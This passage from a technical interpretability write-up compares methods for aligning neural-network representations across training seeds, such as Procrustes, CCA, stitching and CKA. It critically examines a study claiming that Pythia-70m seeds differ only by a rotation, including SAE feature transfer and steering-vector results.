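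tr(RᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(S·VᵀRᵀU) = Σ sᵢWᵢᵢ, with W = VᵀRᵀU.

W is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore at most Σ sᵢ. It reaches that value when W is the identity, which happens when

R = UVᵀ.

The remaining error is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σ sᵢ. If some singular values are zero, the inputs don't determine R along every direction, so several rotations fit equally well. To avoid this for Pythia-70m's 512-dimensional residual stream, we need more than 512 inputs, preferably many more.

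Procrustes ignores rotations and reflections, so a good fit on new inputs shows that the two runs arrange those inputs with the same distances and angles. It doesn't show that the arrangement is built from the same features, or that later layers use it in the same way.

We can check the method by hand. Let run A have the activations (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1) on four inputs. To make run B, we rotate each of these by 30 degrees, which gives (1.73, 1), (−0.5, 0.87), (−1.73, −1) and (0.5, −0.87). Then

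XᵀY = [6.93, 4; −1, 1.73] = [8, 0; 0, 2] · [0.87, 0.5; −0.5, 0.87],

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The right-hand side is already a singular value decomposition, with U equal to the identity, singular values 8 and 2, and Vᵀ equal to the last matrix. So R = UVᵀ is that matrix. It sends (2, 0) to (1.73, 1) and (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.87), which is exactly the 30-degree rotation. The error is 10 + 10 − 2(8 + 2) = 0.

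To make run C, we instead stretch run A's second axis by 3, which gives (2, 0), (0, 3), (−2, 0) and (0, −3). Now XᵀY is diagonal with entries 8 and 6, so the best rotation is the identity. The error is 10 + 26 − 2(8 + 6) = 8, and the explained variance is 1 − 8/26, or 0.69. The overall scale of the residual stream is also free (Section 2), so we might allow one common scaling factor. The best factor is 1.4, but it raises the explained variance only to 0.75, because no combination of rotation and uniform scaling can undo a stretch along one axis.

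### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) first finds the two weighted sums of coordinates, one from each run, that correlate most strongly across inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until no dimensions are left. Each pair has a canonical correlation between 0 and 1.

We can compute all the pairs at once by whitening each run, or rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. The whitened matrices are Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2), and the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. Like Procrustes, CCA compares the runs up to a rotation, but only after whitening has removed any stretching.

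In the example, whitening removes the factor of 3, so in both run A and run C the first axis becomes (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0) across the four inputs and the second becomes (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71). Both canonical correlations are 1, so the match is perfect under CCA, whereas Procrustes left an error of 8.

High canonical correlations show that separate linear probes can read the same information from both runs, but not that the information is equally prominent in both. CCA gives a direction with a millionth of the variance the same weight as the largest direction, so noise can lower the average correlation. SVCCA, a common variant, first discards the smallest principal components. Schiffman avoided the problem by applying CCA only to small subspaces that the task needs.

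### Affine maps and stitching

The least restrictive map here is affine, with any matrix M and any offset b. When we have enough inputs for XᵀX to be invertible, the least-squares solution is M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. In the example, the map from A to C is diagonal with entries 1 and 3, and it fits perfectly. A good affine fit shows only that the second run's activations are linearly predictable from the first's. The reverse need not hold, because the first run may contain information that the second lacks, so it is worth fitting maps in both directions.

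| Method | EV or score for A and B | EV or score for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Best permutation | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Procrustes | 1 | 0.69 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Affine map | 1 | 1 |

The 0.73 in the first row is high only because 30 degrees is a small rotation. If two runs have equal variance but unrelated coordinate frames in hundreds of dimensions, the explained variance without a map is about −1.

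A map with a small reconstruction error may still distort the directions that a network relies on most. Stitching tests for this by running an input through the first network's early layers, applying the map, and passing the result through the second network's later layers. We can fit the map to the activations by least squares, or train it on the task with both networks frozen.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared these two ways of fitting the map on pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds. On ResNet-20, stitched networks with maps trained on the task were almost as accurate as the second network, and they kept 80% of its accuracy even at the worst layer. Least-squares maps did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others. At later layers, Procrustes maps did as well as least-squares maps.

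The better results from task training are harder to interpret. A trained map is an extra layer, and it can learn to produce whatever activations lead the second network to the right answer. Csiszárik and colleagues started the map at the least-squares solution, and as its accuracy improved, its output moved further from the second network's real activations. They also found that stitching could work surprisingly well between a network trained on ImageNet photographs and one trained on celebrity faces. Successful stitching therefore shows that the first run's activations contain information the second can use, which is much weaker than showing that both runs have the same features.

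Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between language models of different sizes from the same family. They trained one map from the smaller model to the larger and another back, minimising the reconstruction error in both directions plus a penalty for failing to undo each other. The table gives the next-token losses, where lower is better.

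| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small stitched into large | Large stitched into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to the original. That seems fair for GPT-2 small stitched into medium, which does about as well as the small model alone. The Pythia hybrids and the small-to-large Gemma hybrid do worse than either of the models they combine. Mapping a small model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1% in every pair, but this is weak evidence of shared features, because a map that only adds zeros is also perfectly reversible.

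An affine map can transfer an entire SAE from a small model to a large one. We map the large model's activation down, run the small model's SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. These steps combine into a new SAE whose encoder includes the downward map and whose decoder includes the upward one. The transferred SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the large model. One reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a transferred SAE can only read and write within a subspace no larger than the small model's residual stream. The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair, it reached explained variance of around 90% with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

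Some individual directions transferred better than others. A probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160m as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. Steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. Features that track sentence structure transferred more consistently than features that track meaning, some of which hardly transferred at all. A map can therefore fit well on average and still fail for some features. These experiments compare models of different sizes rather than different seeds, but they show that an affine map can be useful even when it is far from perfect.

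### Why looser maps show less

The worked example is too easy a test for CCA. Its inputs come in opposite pairs, so each run has only two independent activations. If another run sent the first two inputs to any two linearly independent vectors, and the other two inputs to the negatives of those vectors, CCA would still give a perfect match with run A.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves a general version of this. Suppose each run's activation vectors are linearly independent and have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Then some invertible matrix maps one run's activations exactly onto the other's, just as we can map any basis of a space onto any other. A score that doesn't change under invertible linear maps therefore gives both runs the same value. For example, if we passed 400 inputs through Pythia-70m, CCA would match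 its 512-dimensional activations perfectly with 512 columns of random numbers.

Adding inputs reduces overfitting only gradually. If the two runs' features are independent Gaussian noise with d dimensions, a least-squares map fitted on n inputs has an expected explained variance of d/(n − 1) on those inputs. With 512 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5, even though the runs are unrelated.

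Kornblith and colleagues recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA), which fits no map. For each run, we make a table of the inner products between every pair of inputs, XXᵀ for the first and YYᵀ for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables when we treat each one as a long list of numbers. It equals

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

In the worked example, CKA is 1 for runs A and B because a rotation doesn't change it, and 0.62 for A and C because a stretch does.

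To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was at the same depth. CKA matched the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA between 1.4% and 10.6%, depending on how they averaged the correlations. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every method did reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best.

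CKA also can't move a feature from one run to another, because it produces a number rather than a map. A low score doesn't imply that the second network can't use the activations. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. There was almost no loss of accuracy even when CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average CKA of 0.92 for stitched pairs of ResNets from different seeds.

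The table of free transformations in the previous section is the best guide to choosing a map. For the residual stream, the table allows a rotation or reflection, which we can fit with Procrustes. We can also fit a less constrained affine map as a diagnostic. If it predicts new residual activations much better than the Procrustes map does, the runs differ by more than a free change of coordinates.

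### Cosine similarity depends on the frame

The stretch that turned run A into run C also changes which activations look similar. Take two activations of run A, (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is 4 − 1 = 3 and both have length √5, so their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. After the stretch they are (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their inner product is 4 − 9 = −5 and both have length √13, so their cosine is −5/13, or about −0.38. They seemed fairly similar before and now seem opposed, yet a next layer that divides the second coordinate by 3 would compute exactly what it did before.

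Cain describes this as a change of metric. If an invertible matrix D changes the coordinates, the inner product of u and v becomes uᵀGv, with G = DᵀD. In the example, G is diagonal with entries 1 and 9, so the second coordinate counts nine times as much as before. For a rotation, G is the identity.

Cain also varied the strength of the stretch in a small image classifier, measuring it by the ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest. At a ratio of 20, cosines changed by about 0.08 on average, and 37% of activations had a different nearest neighbour. The average change is far smaller than in our example, which uses two vectors that are especially sensitive to the stretch.

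Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied whether different seeds really produce such stretches, starting with linear autoencoders, which are two-layer networks without nonlinearities that compress an input and rebuild it. With plain gradient descent and no regularisation, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances, nearest neighbours or CKA within the chosen tolerances, however much data they had. Each run kept a stretch that depended on its initial weights. With weight decay or very small initial weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. With that much data, pairs trained by any of these methods agreed on the subspace that held the information.

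The results for image networks were less clear. In the larger experiments, all 96 pairs agreed on distances and neighbours with weight decay. But all 96 also agreed on neighbours without it, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. Real training may leave less stretch than the linear theory suggests.

An affine map can change the angle between two feature directions when it carries them from one run to another. Procrustes preserves that angle, so it is the safer choice if we then compare features by cosine similarity.

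### Checking a fitted map

We should fit the map on one set of inputs and score it on another, because even Procrustes can overfit badly. For example, ten random activations in 512 dimensions have almost equal lengths and are almost at right angles to one another. The same is true of ten activations from an unrelated network, so some rotation carries one set almost exactly onto the other, but that rotation will fail on an eleventh input. With language models, the fitting and scoring inputs should also come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations.

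The score also needs a chance level. We can estimate one by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each activation in the first run has a partner from the wrong input, and then repeating the whole procedure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a test that works with any similarity score. With K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

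If none of 199 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 0.005. Gröger and colleagues also define a calibrated score. They find a threshold τ that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed, set any score below it to zero, and rescale the rest as (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), so a perfect match still scores 1.

Chance levels depend heavily on the set-up. Gröger and colleagues show that those of CKA and Procrustes scores grow with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wider networks can look more alike by chance. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also raises chance levels for deeper networks, which offer more pairs to try. Repeating the search within every shuffle corrects for this. When Gröger and colleagues applied these corrections to vision and language models, the evidence that larger models converge on the same global geometry largely disappeared, but agreement on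 nearest neighbours remained.

Shi and colleagues found a problem with part of this conclusion. They show that the chance level of CKA is

√(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1),

where PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance. Two runs with a participation ratio of 100 would have a chance CKA of about 0.1 on 1,024 inputs. When we search over layers, the threshold mostly reflects the layer pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair that matches best. Across three sizes of the LLaMA-1 model, this calibration changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. At a layer fixed in advance, the calibrated trend stayed positive. Choosing the layer before looking at the scores is therefore safer than searching and correcting afterwards.

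Any two networks that respond to the same text will have something in common, even if it's only which words are present, so a map between them can easily beat shuffled pairs. An untrained network is a useful second control because it processes the same inputs but hasn't learned anything. Kornblith and colleagues found much lower CKA between trained and untrained networks than between trained ones.

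We also need to know how high the score could have been. When McCann applied an SAE to another seed of Pythia-70m after fitting a rotation, the explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the layer. The SAE's score on the run it was trained on was never more than 0.025 higher, so most of the error came from the SAE rather than from differences between the runs. (McCann also claims that the fitted rotations look uniformly random, which the next section examines.) The right reference depends on what we measure, but it should include the errors that would occur even if the model seed stayed the same.

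Finally, a few directions with high variance can dominate a fit. Suppose two runs share one direction with variance 100, and each has 50 other directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other run's. With unlimited data, the four methods give very different results:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.995 |
| Affine map, EV | 0.67 |
| Procrustes, EV | 0.33 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.02 |

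These results are all calculated correctly. CKA weights each direction by its variance in both runs, so the shared direction dominates the score, while CCA counts all 51 directions equally. Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in real networks, where the last hidden layers of their CIFAR-10 classifiers shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions across runs, one for each class. The outlier coordinates in transformer residual streams could have the same effect.

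A simple check is to remove the largest principal components from both runs and fit the map again. The remaining directions still differ in importance, though, and variance is a poor guide to which ones matter. Csiszárik and colleagues restricted stitching maps to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions and found that maps trained on the task clearly outperformed maps fitted to explain as much variance as possible. It therefore helps to report the stitched network's loss alongside the explained variance.

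## Testing whether two runs differ only by a rotation

A good Procrustes fit shows that two runs arrange their inputs in similar ways. McCann makes a stronger claim, the rotation hypothesis, that two runs compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If that is right, every SAE feature and steering vector from one run should work in the other after one matrix multiplication. McCann reports enough numbers to test the claim step by step, and several don't fit it well.

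### The models and the main result

McCann began with a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It reads strings of three kinds of brackets. At each position it outputs the current bracket, how many brackets are still open, and whether a matching error has already occurred. In one group of five seeds, all the runs used the first seed's embedding and output weights, which were frozen, so only the layers in between could differ. A second group of five seeds trained independently.

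The larger test used nine seeds of Pythia-70m. McCann recorded activations on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens, and trained SAEs with 4,096 features for the 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann then chose one seed as the reference and applied its SAE to the other eight at seven points in the residual stream, first directly and then after fitting a rotation at each point.

| Measurement (range across layers) | Brackets, shared ends | Brackets, independent | Pythia-70m |
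|---|---|---|---|
| SAE explained variance, no map | Negative at every internal point | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| SAE explained variance, after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of the rotation from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

Without a map, the positive Pythia scores come from the earliest layers, and every mean from the third block onward was negative. After rotation, the scores on the bracket model with shared ends were within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own run. McCann's introduction also gives the 0.025 figure for Pythia, but the detailed results give only the range of 0.85 to 0.99.

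### What a high reconstruction score shows

An SAE's explained variance measures how well its output matches its input. Here the input is an activation from run B, rotated into run A's frame. The score doesn't measure how closely that rotated activation resembles run A's activation for the same token.

For example, suppose run A stores the two features from the first section, x₁ for plurality and x₂ for past tense, as (2x₁, x₂), while run B stores them as (2x₂, x₁). Both runs produce the same four vectors, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so an SAE that perfectly rebuilds run A's vectors also perfectly rebuilds run B's. But on run B, the SAE's plurality feature fires for the past tense.

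As a control on the bracket model, McCann ran the SAE on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. McCann uses this to show how badly direct transfer fails, since the SAE reconstructs random noise better than it reconstructs activations from another seed. The control also shows that the test is easy to pass after rotation. The noise has no features beyond the directions and sizes of its variance, so a rotation that only lined up the two runs' covariances would probably score about as well. Shared features could add at most a few hundredths to the score. McCann gives no such control for Pythia.

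Real activations differ from matched noise in ways that matter to a network. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, summarised each layer of a GPT-2-size transformer in two ways, by its best linear fit and by its average local slope. The two summaries must agree for Gaussian inputs. Their cosine was 0.98 on matched noise but only 0.44 on real activations. A test therefore misses a lot of structure if real activations and matched noise pass it almost equally well.

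McCann doesn't report how much variance the Procrustes fit explains on new text, which would be the most direct measure. The closest available measure is whether SAE features fire on the same tokens. McCann ran one SAE on both runs' activations for the same text and correlated each feature's strength in one run with its strength in the other. On Pythia, the average correlation was 0.009 to 0.075 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation.

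That increase is the study's best evidence that the runs share content, because matching covariances alone would not make features fire on the same tokens. But the Pythia numbers don't support McCann's conclusion that rotation accounts for all but a small part of the difference between the runs. A correlation of 0.44 means one run's firing linearly predicts about 19% of the variance in the other's, compared with about 6% at a correlation of 0.25.

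The remainder could still be less serious than it looks, because an SAE feature is zero below a threshold and a small error in the activation can switch it off. We could measure this effect by adding noise with the same covariance as the Procrustes errors to run A's activations and seeing how far the firing correlations fall. If they also fall to about 0.4, the low correlations mostly reflect the SAE's sensitivity to small errors.

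### How random is the fitted rotation?

McCann also claims that the fitted rotations are Haar-random. This is what we would expect from plain gradient descent, but Adam makes it less certain. The first piece of evidence is the distance between the rotation R and the identity. Expanding the square gives

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

The trace of a Haar-random rotation has mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance should be close to √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2d). For 512 dimensions, that is 32 ± 0.03. The middle 80% of values should lie between 31.96 and 32.04, and McCann found 31.94 to 32.03.

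The independent bracket models match the prediction less well. McCann describes their distances as within 5% of it, but the standard deviation in 64 dimensions is only 0.09, so the lowest value, 10.80, is almost six standard deviations below the prediction. That distance corresponds to a trace of 5.7. One likely reason is that every bracket model has the same fixed six-dimensional position signal, which gives the runs a few directions in common.

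A distance near √(2d) is also weak evidence of randomness. It shows only that the trace is near zero, and Oskin notes that any two unrelated orthogonal matrices will be about this far apart. For example, the map that shifts every coordinate by one place and moves the last to the front has trace zero and, when d = 512, a distance of exactly 32.

McCann therefore compared the eigenvalues of R with those of simulated Haar rotations. A rotation's eigenvalues lie on the unit circle in the complex plane. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a gap of 0.0027 and a p-value of 1.000. But the one-place shift would also pass this test, because its eigenvalues are exactly evenly spaced around the circle. The p-value is also misleading because the test assumes independent observations, whereas the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each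 other and so spread out more evenly than independent draws. Independent samples of the same sizes would typically differ by about 0.013, or five times the observed gap.

In a third, more informative check, McCann looked for the permutation closest to R. It was at a distance of 29.6, about as close as the best permutation gets to a random matrix. If the two runs had the same axes in a different order, with half the signs flipped, some permutation would be within about 22.6 of R. This is good evidence against the shuffled-axes explanation that Section 2 left open, provided the data determine most of R.

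That condition may not hold. Procrustes fills in R arbitrarily along directions in which the activations don't vary, and McCann notes that Pythia's activations before the first block have extremely low rank. The Haar test still includes the rotations fitted to those activations. Fitting R to shuffled input pairs would also typically give a matrix at a distance near √(2d), so a random-looking R isn't evidence that the runs match.

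### Drift within one training run

McCann also fitted rotations between checkpoints of the same run. For one Pythia seed, an SAE had an explained variance of 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on. When it was moved between steps 3,000 and 143,000 at one layer, its explained variance was −0.86 without the rotation and 0.73 with it. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81.

In 512 dimensions, nearly all rotations are at a distance close to 32, and the fraction within 16.81 is vanishingly small. McCann is therefore wrong to infer from this distance, about half of 32, that drift covers about half the volume of the space of rotations. If every plane turned by the same angle θ, the distance would be √(2d(1 − cos θ)), which makes θ about 44 degrees, so the two checkpoints have clearly related frames. The SAE still failed without a map, which shows that negative explained variance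 alone isn't evidence that two frames are unrelated.

The gap of 0.18 that remains after rotation also suggests that something besides the frame changed during training. McCann, in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the study, calls the checkpoint result the most dubious part of the experiment because it comes from one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints.

The fitted rotation's distance from the identity can be misleading, as the same comparison on the bracket model shows. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000, the SAE transferred well at every layer without any map, with explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95. But at the input embedding, the fitted rotation was 10.4 from the identity, close to the random value of 11.31. The input's use of few directions is a more likely explanation than large drift, which is McCann's interpretation. Nine meaningful tokens and six position coordinates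 can span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions, so the data leave at least 49 undetermined.

### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and matched the SAEs' decoder directions before fitting any rotation. On Pythia, the average cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. At least 99% of features had a match above 0.5 at intermediate layers, but only 62% did at the last layer.

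This is very hard to reconcile with randomly rotated frames. The cosine between two unrelated directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.044 for d = 512. The best of m candidates should have a cosine of no more than about

√(2 ln m / d) = √(2 × 8.32 / 512) = 0.18

when m = 4,096. A more exact calculation gives an average of 0.16. A cosine of 0.5 would be more than 11 standard deviations from zero, so even one such match would be astonishing.

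McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders receive activations in rotated frames. But an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same space, because the decoder reconstructs the encoder's input. If one run's activations are rotated relative to another's, the decoder directions that reconstruct them should be rotated too. So either the frames are related, or the decoder directions reflect something other than the runs' activations.

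The SAEs' starting weights could explain why the decoders match. If McCann gave every SAE the same random starting dictionary and training changed it only a little, the decoders would match regardless of what the models had learned. The change needn't be tiny, because if two copies of a unit vector each move a distance ε in unrelated directions, their cosine becomes 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.92 when ε is 0.3.

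Two comparisons make this plausible. First, McCann's SAEs were trained on about 65,000 tokens, possibly over many passes, while EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, used 8 billion tokens when it compared SAE seeds on Pythia-160m. Second, when Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with different seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Their SAEs were much larger than McCann's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it would be odd for SAEs on different models to agree far better than SAEs on the same model.

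McCann's paper doesn't say whether the SAEs started from the same weights, so this is only a hypothesis. The released code should show whether they did. We could also test it by retraining the SAEs with a different SAE seed for each run. If the frames are unrelated, the average best cosine should then fall to about 0.16.

Another test would be to rotate one of the existing dictionaries by R before matching it with the other. Shared features should match well after the rotation, whereas a match inherited from the starting weights should disappear. McCann argues that high decoder cosines in earlier work on SAE universality hide the same failure to transfer, but that argument would be much weaker if the cosines in this study came from the starting weights.

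### Weights and ablation effects

If two networks differed only by the free transformations in Section 2, we could transform one set of weights into the other exactly. McCann tried this on the bracket models with shared embeddings and outputs, searching over head orderings, rotations within heads, neuron orderings and scalings, and a rotation of the residual stream. The smallest mean squared error for the worst-matching weight matrix was between 0.26 and 0.30, far above the threshold of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance.

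Some of this mismatch may come from the search. McCann tried to align weights and activations together by minimising

(1 − λ) × weight error + λ × activation error,

with λ as high as 100. As written, this rewards a larger weight error whenever λ exceeds 1. At λ = 1, only the activation error remains, and Procrustes minimises that exactly. Yet McCann reports a worse activation error for every positive λ than for λ = 0, which means that the optimiser did not find the minimum. One possible reason is that the formula used for R, the Cayley transform, cannot produce reflections. McCann concludes that the best rotations for weights and activations lie in disconnected regions, but this experiment can't establish that.

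McCann also tested whether each part of the network matters equally in both runs. The bracket model has eight attention heads and two feed-forward blocks. McCann replaced each part's output with its average, recorded the change in loss, and used the effects in the first seed to predict those in an aligned second seed. The correlations for the four pairs were 0.52, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99. Three of these pairs passed the test for matching behaviour.

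Ten points are too few to measure a correlation precisely. An observed value of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.89. A single part can also dominate the correlation, since one head in the first seed had an effect of 23 while others had almost none. Even so, the effects don't match as they would in two copies of one network. The two runs may divide the same computation differently among their heads, which would change these effects even if the residual streams were rotated copies of each other.

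### Steering vectors

McCann took steering vectors from one seed, each the difference between average activations for two contrasting sets of inputs, and added them to another. On the bracket models with shared ends, a vector that shifts the predicted depth had nearly the same effect in the other seeds. A second vector, which suppresses the flag for invalid strings, needed about four times the dose. A third, for closing brackets, had no effect at a low dose in its own seed but reduced accuracy by 0.183 in the others.

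McCann calls this last result inverted transfer, and also found it for all three Pythia vectors (for sentiment, names and the size of numbers). McCann measured each vector's effect by the KL divergence, or how much the model's output probabilities change. The effect was 1.8 to 10 times as large in the other seeds as in the original seed.

These measurements show that vectors from another run can be more disruptive, but not that they have the opposite effect. The ratios can't show a reversal because KL divergence is never negative. A sentiment vector that made text much more positive could have the same KL divergence as one that made it much more negative. The bracket result doesn't show a reversal either, since the vector had no effect in its own seed at that dose.

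If R is Haar-random, the cosine between a vector v and its correct counterpart Rv is close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Adding v to the wrong run should therefore push the activation in a nearly unrelated direction and have no consistent effect on sentiment, so we shouldn't expect a reversal. To detect one, we would need a signed measure, such as the difference between the scores of positive and negative words.

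The obvious next experiment is to rotate the vectors first. The paper describes only tests of unrotated vectors, although its abstract states that the fitted rotation transfers steering vectors between models, and McCann later calls this prediction "confirmed qualitatively" on Pythia. *Features of SAEs are universal* predicts that rotating the vectors will improve the results. The failure of unrotated vectors is compatible with that prediction but doesn't test it.

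### One rotation or one for each layer

McCann fitted a separate rotation at every layer, although the architecture's exact symmetry allows only one rotation, shared across layers. The Haar test pools 56 rotations, from eight pairs of runs at seven points each. If the runs in each pair differed only by this symmetry, the seven rotations for that pair would be identical, so there would be only eight rotations to test. If all 56 were independent random rotations, the runs would differ by more than a change of coordinates.

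Oskin came closer to testing for a single rotation, using models the size of GPT-2 small that differ only in their training seed. For two of these models, Oskin aligned the read-outs, which are the directions each model uses to compute its scores for the next token. The aligned read-outs agreed with an R² of 0.81. Oskin then compared the directions in which the intermediate layers represent concepts.

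These directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for a random orientation. The same measurement within one model has a noise floor of about 20 degrees, so the method can detect matching frames. Oskin concludes that the task determines the read-out but not the intermediate frame.

If one rotation related the two runs, the rotation that aligned their read-outs should also have aligned their intermediate layers. Therefore, at face value, Oskin's result is evidence against a pure change of coordinates. McCann's fits could still succeed on the same models, because each layer would get its own best-fitting rotation.

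A rotation fitted to the read-outs could fail on the intermediate layers even if some other rotation worked everywhere. Oskin finds that intermediate layers mostly write in directions nearly orthogonal to the read-out of the final answer, and cites earlier work showing that read-out matrices barely use a large part of the residual stream. The fitted rotation would be poorly determined in that part, which may be where the concepts are. A better test would fit the rotation to activations from one intermediate layer and apply it to the rest.

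### Controls for a rotation claim

A study that wants to show that two runs differ only by a rotation could run the following checks in order.

1. **Score the alignment itself.** Report the explained variance of the Procrustes fit on new documents, with the affine, shuffled and untrained comparisons from the previous section.
2. **Use one rotation for every layer.** Prepare the normalisation layers as in Section 2, fit R at one layer, and apply it unchanged to the others. To avoid undetermined directions, fit R on two separate halves of the data and keep only the directions on which the two fits agree.
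3. **Match only the covariances.** Rotate the principal axes of one run onto those of the other in order of variance, with random signs, and apply the SAE. A Procrustes rotation should beat this by a clear margin before we credit its score to shared features.
4. **Compare firing on the same tokens.** Report correlations for each feature, with the added-noise experiment as a reference for how high they could be.
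5. **Vary the SAE seed.** Give every SAE its own starting weights and match decoder directions both before and after applying R. Include two SAEs trained on the same run as a reference.
6. **Test the randomness of R separately.** Use only the directions that the data determine, and compare R with the best signed permutation as well as with Haar draws. The runs could be rotated copies even if R were not random.
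7. **Intervene with rotated vectors.** Steer the second run with v, Rv, a random vector of the same length, and a vector computed from that run itself. Measure a signed effect on the intended behaviour. Rv should work about as well as the run's own vector, and clearly better than v or the random one.

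## Measuring which sparse-autoencoder features recur

McCann compared SAEs across model seeds, so a mismatch could come from the models or from the SAEs. We can measure the effect of SAE training alone by training SAEs with different seeds on the same network. Any mismatch then can't be caused by a rotation between networks.

### What an SAE leaves free

An SAE with ReLU has the same symmetries as a ReLU MLP block, so we can reorder and rescale its features without changing its output. Paulo and Belrose point out that the standard training recipe fixes their scale by giving every decoder direction length 1. Cosine similarity ignores length, and matching each feature to the most similar one in the other SAE makes the order irrelevant, so any remaining disagreement is a real difference between the two dictionaries.

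Such differences are possible because many different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well, with nearly the same SAE loss. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for percentage signs while another has separate features for percentages in financial and medical text.

The number of near-ties depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The standard SAE in the first section uses ReLU and an L1 penalty on the total size of the entries of z. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of z for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

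### Matching features between two SAEs

To decide whether a feature recurs, we compute the cosine between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the other SAE. If the highest cosine reaches a threshold θ, we count the feature as shared. The usual threshold is 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. This is loose, but chance matches are still very unlikely in hundreds of dimensions, as the previous section explains.

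Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule. They computed the optimal one-to-one matching between features twice, once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. According to EleutherAI, this threshold excludes over 99% of the features for which the two matchings disagree.

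By this rule, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160m, shared 42% of their features. The 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B from the previous section came from SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block. On Pythia, the overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies had reported overlaps above 90% on GPT-2, but with smaller ReLU dictionaries.

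Comparing only two SAEs can't show whether every feature has a moderate chance of recurring or whether some nearly always recur and others almost never do. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160m. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight SAEs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would appear in none of them. In fact, about 35% did, so features must differ greatly in how often they recur.

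Features that recurred in more seeds had better automatic explanations on average, but some unmatched features were also easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its cosine similarity with the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. So if an SAE has no feature for a concept, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

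### Estimating how often each feature returns

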